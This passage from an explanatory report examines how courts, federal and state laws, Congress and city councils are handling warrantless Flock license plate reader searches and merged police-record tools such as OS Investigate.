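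A federal judge in Oklahoma, Sara Hill, reached the opposite result in October. A Tulsa County deputy had searched Flock for a passing car and entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, though he knew only that it had a California plate. The search returned a month of data, with more than 50 sightings in several states. Hill called the system "indiscriminate mass surveillance" and barred prosecutors from using the evidence found in the car, according to Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026).

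In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive. He wrote that the cameras provide a "snapshot" of a car at one moment and collect little information (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). An Ohio court has also ruled that police need no warrant (Frank, 2026, *Courts Are Undecided As To Whether Police Need Warrants*).

| Case | Location data | Approximate rate | Fourth Amendment search? |
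|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter*, 2018 | 127 days of phone records | 101 points a day | Yes |
| *Schmidt* (Norfolk), January 2026 | Four and a half months of plate scans | 2 to 3 full plate readings a day | No |
| *Chatrie*, June 2026 | About two hours of phone records | One point every two minutes | Yes |
| *Riley*, September 2026 | Four photographs from each of two cities | Too few for a daily rate | No |
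| Oklahoma, October 2026 | A month of plate scans from several states | About 2 sightings a day | Yes |

The Norfolk and Oklahoma cases had opposite results despite similar rates of sightings, so the amount of data alone can't explain the different results. The Oklahoma search covered several states, and *Chatrie* had been decided by then. The deputy's flimsy reasons may also have influenced the judge, although an officer's reasons normally matter to whether a search was justified, not to whether a search took place.

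A Flock spokesman said Hill's decision "goes against the overwhelming weight of authority." Matthew Tokson, a law professor, sees the trend differently in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026). More rulings have favored Flock than gone against it, but many of those in its favor came before *Chatrie*. Of the California, Oklahoma and Alabama decisions, which all came later, only Oklahoma's favored the driver.

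Appeals courts will have more influence than any of these trial judges. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, heard arguments on the question in July and hadn't ruled when Kerr wrote in mid-September. Until the appeals courts or the Supreme Court settle the matter, whether a query needs a warrant may depend on which court hears the case.

### Applying the cases to a merged search

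A court probably wouldn't treat a query of only a department's own arrest records and case files as a Fourth Amendment search, no matter how fast the software runs it. Officers already hold those records and have always been allowed to read them. The repeat-arrest prompt could therefore be lawful under the Fourth Amendment but still be a poor way to choose people to investigate.

A query that adds weeks of plate scans from many agencies is easier to challenge. The *Riley* judge found that the photographs did not reveal the defendant's family, political, professional, religious or sexual associations. OS Investigate can return a person's relatives, and its associate search looks for cars that travel near each other. A defendant whose merged results contained such details could argue that they revealed associations that the photographs in *Riley* did not.

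Prosecutors could reply that the names of relatives came from a commercial identity database and that only the scans concern movement. They could also invoke the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. *Chatrie* narrowed that doctrine for phone locations, but a home address in a broker's file is much less revealing than a phone's movements. The challenge will be stronger if the scans reveal a good deal on their own and the other records explain what the scans mean. A single scan joined to a home address probably wouldn't be enough.

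The Supreme Court has approved one common inference from joined records. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a deputy looked up a plate, learned that the owner's license had been revoked, and stopped the truck without checking who was driving. The Court held that he could reasonably assume it was the owner, as long as he knew nothing that pointed to someone else. That rule covers a brief stop, not an arrest. What a search tool shows an officer can therefore affect whether a stop is legal. If it shows that the owner is in his sixties and the officer can see a young woman at the wheel, the assumption no longer holds.

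Even when a defendant shows that a search was unlawful, courts often admit the evidence if officers reasonably relied on a warrant or on binding court decisions. This is called the good-faith exception. NC Criminal Law expects it to defeat Chatrie's own challenge. The Oklahoma defendant did get the evidence excluded, so even where the law is unsettled, a lawyer has reason to ask how police found a client.

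### Federal and state rules on the data

Statutes and regulations can restrict police records whether or not a query is a Fourth Amendment search. Most regulate a particular kind of record and become harder to apply once software joins that kind to others.

The federal regulation on shared criminal intelligence files, 28 CFR Part 23, comes closest to regulating profiles of people. It applies to intelligence systems that are shared by several agencies and funded by a major federal crime-control program. An agency may add a person only if it has reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in crime. It generally may not collect information about someone's political or religious views or associations unless it directly relates to the crime. The agency must delete or revalidate each entry within five years.

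The regulation mostly doesn't apply to ordinary plate scans, dispatch logs and case files, because they don't meet its definition of criminal intelligence. It could apply to a merged profile if an agency stored it in a covered system. If the software identified someone as an associate only because two cars often passed the same cameras, that link would probably not meet the reasonable suspicion test.

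But OS Investigate can assemble a profile on request and show it to one officer. If nobody submits the profile to a shared intelligence system, an agency can argue that the regulation does not apply. The regulation dates from 1980, when a profile existed only if someone had compiled and filed it. OS Investigate can rebuild the same profile at any time, which gives police much of the benefit of a stored file without creating one.

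The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 limits what state motor vehicle departments may disclose about drivers, including their names and addresses. It lets police obtain this information for official work, so it does little to restrict genuine investigations. It does not let an officer look up a former partner for personal reasons, and the former partner can sue.

This law doesn't cover a plate scan, because the record comes from a camera rather than a motor vehicle department. It does cover the owner's name and address if they came from the department, even after someone resells them. If a broker got the same address from another source, such as a magazine subscription, the law doesn't apply. An auditor therefore needs to know where each field in a joined result came from, and a summary written by a language model may not show that.

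States have regulated plate readers more directly. A Virginia law that took effect on July 1, 2025, limits ordinary retention to 21 days and sharing to agencies within the state. It also limits police use of the cameras, mainly to criminal investigations, searches for missing or endangered people, and certain alerts. A pattern search that starts without a crime would be hard to fit within those limits. But the Institute for Justice (2026) says Virginia agencies are failing to comply with the law.

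California lets police share plate data only with other public agencies, and requires agencies to publish a usage policy and keep records of access. The ACLU reports that the state's attorney general told police to stop sharing the data with federal agencies and other states. Mountain View discovered that a setting in Flock's software can allow prohibited sharing without local police knowing. In Illinois, the secretary of state began an audit after EFF research showed that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data in violation of state law.

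| Rule | Does it cover the original record? | Does it cover the joined result? |
|---|---|---|
| 28 CFR Part 23 | Mostly no | Only if an agency stores it in a covered intelligence system |
| Driver's Privacy Protection Act | Yes for registration records, no for plate scans | Only personal details that came from a motor vehicle department |
| Virginia's plate reader law | Yes for plate scans | Probably the scans in it, but not arrest records or a broker's data |
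| California's plate reader law | Yes for plate scans | Probably the scans in it, but not arrest records or a broker's data |

The entries for the two state laws include "probably" because a sentence in a summary isn't the plate scan itself. If the tool writes that a car was outside a clinic on Tuesday and an officer shares only that sentence, a court would have to decide whether he has shared plate data, though he has certainly shared what the law was meant to protect. Virginia's 21-day limit also doesn't cover data that police have downloaded, as the Norfolk judge noted.

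### What Congress has done

In his August letter to Flock, Senator Josh Hawley wrote that Congress "never authorized the network your industry has built," according to his office. He also wrote that the company's policies are, in practice, the only safeguards for hundreds of millions of Americans. That claim overlooks state laws such as Virginia's, but it is more accurate about merging records, which the rules above hardly address.

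Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on September 23. He had invited the chief executives of Flock, Axon, Motorola Solutions and Verkada, but all declined to testify, according to Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026). The senators heard from experts and from Lindsey Isaacs, the Florida driver police wrongly arrested.

Alasdair Whitney of the Institute for Justice presented a model bill that would usually require a warrant before officials look at historical location data, and would also limit retention and sharing. The bill would substantially restrict pattern searches and associate searches, which depend on past scans, but would have less effect on searches that use only arrest records and addresses. Whitney said such limits would not stop police from finding a missing child or a stolen car.

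FBI Director Kash Patel had defended current practice a week earlier, testifying that local cameras collect information "where there is no reasonable expectation of privacy" (quoted in Roll Call, *Flock cameras controversy set for Senate hearing*, 2026). Most courts had agreed with him about plate reader queries, but judges are now disputing what he presented as settled.

House members have introduced at least four bills:

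- Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, would bar federal money for the cameras or their data, except for tolls and border security.
- Keith Self, a Texas Republican, would also restrict federal money, and would require a warrant when federal officials use data from state or local Flock cameras, except in emergencies.
- Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, would make some transportation money conditional on states banning plate readers for most purposes. They could still use them for tolls, stolen vehicles and missing people.
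- Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, would ban federal agencies from buying or running systems that track people through plate readers, facial recognition or other biometrics.

As Roll Call describes them, these bills cover cameras, tracking systems and their data, and none sets rules for joining scans to other police records. Massie's bill could still reduce merged searches by making scans harder to pay for, but a city could continue with its own money. Self's warrant rule wouldn't apply to local detectives. Any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

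### Oklahoma City and Columbia

Local councils can act faster because they control the contracts. On August 18, 2026, Oklahoma City's council voted 5–3 to renew its Flock contract for a year, at $270,000 for 90 cameras, or $3,000 per camera. Nearly 30 residents and activists spoke, and none supported the renewal, according to Frank (2026), in *Oklahoma City renews Flock surveillance camera contract despite privacy concerns*.

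*City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras* (Smothers, 2026) reports that this was the third renewal since 2023 but the first with oversight terms, which the council added in a detailed amendment. The police chief announced that the department would cut data retention from 30 days to seven and leave Flock's nationwide database. Officers must give a reason for each search, and the system will log the search under their name. A later chief could reverse a department policy without asking the council, so residents may want to check which of the chief's promises are in the amendment.

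According to The Next Web, WIRED published its findings on OS Investigate on the day of the council's vote, so whoever wrote the terms probably didn't have that tool in mind. The new limits would leave fewer scans to search, but they wouldn't stop software from combining those scans with the city's own arrest records. A council that wants cameras without merged searches could require its own approval before anyone connects the scans to another source.

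The city council of Columbia, Missouri, voted 5–2 on November 9 not to renew its contract with Flock, after a hearing at which dozens of residents urged the city to stop working with the company, according to Matos (2026), in *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety*.

Tokson reports that more than 80 cities have canceled or declined to renew plate reader contracts. Even if all of those contracts were with Flock, those cities would be little more than 1 percent of the roughly 6,000 communities with its cameras. A city that ends its contract stops adding scans from its own streets, but cameras in other towns can still scan its residents' plates, and their arrest records and addresses remain in databases that the contract never covered.
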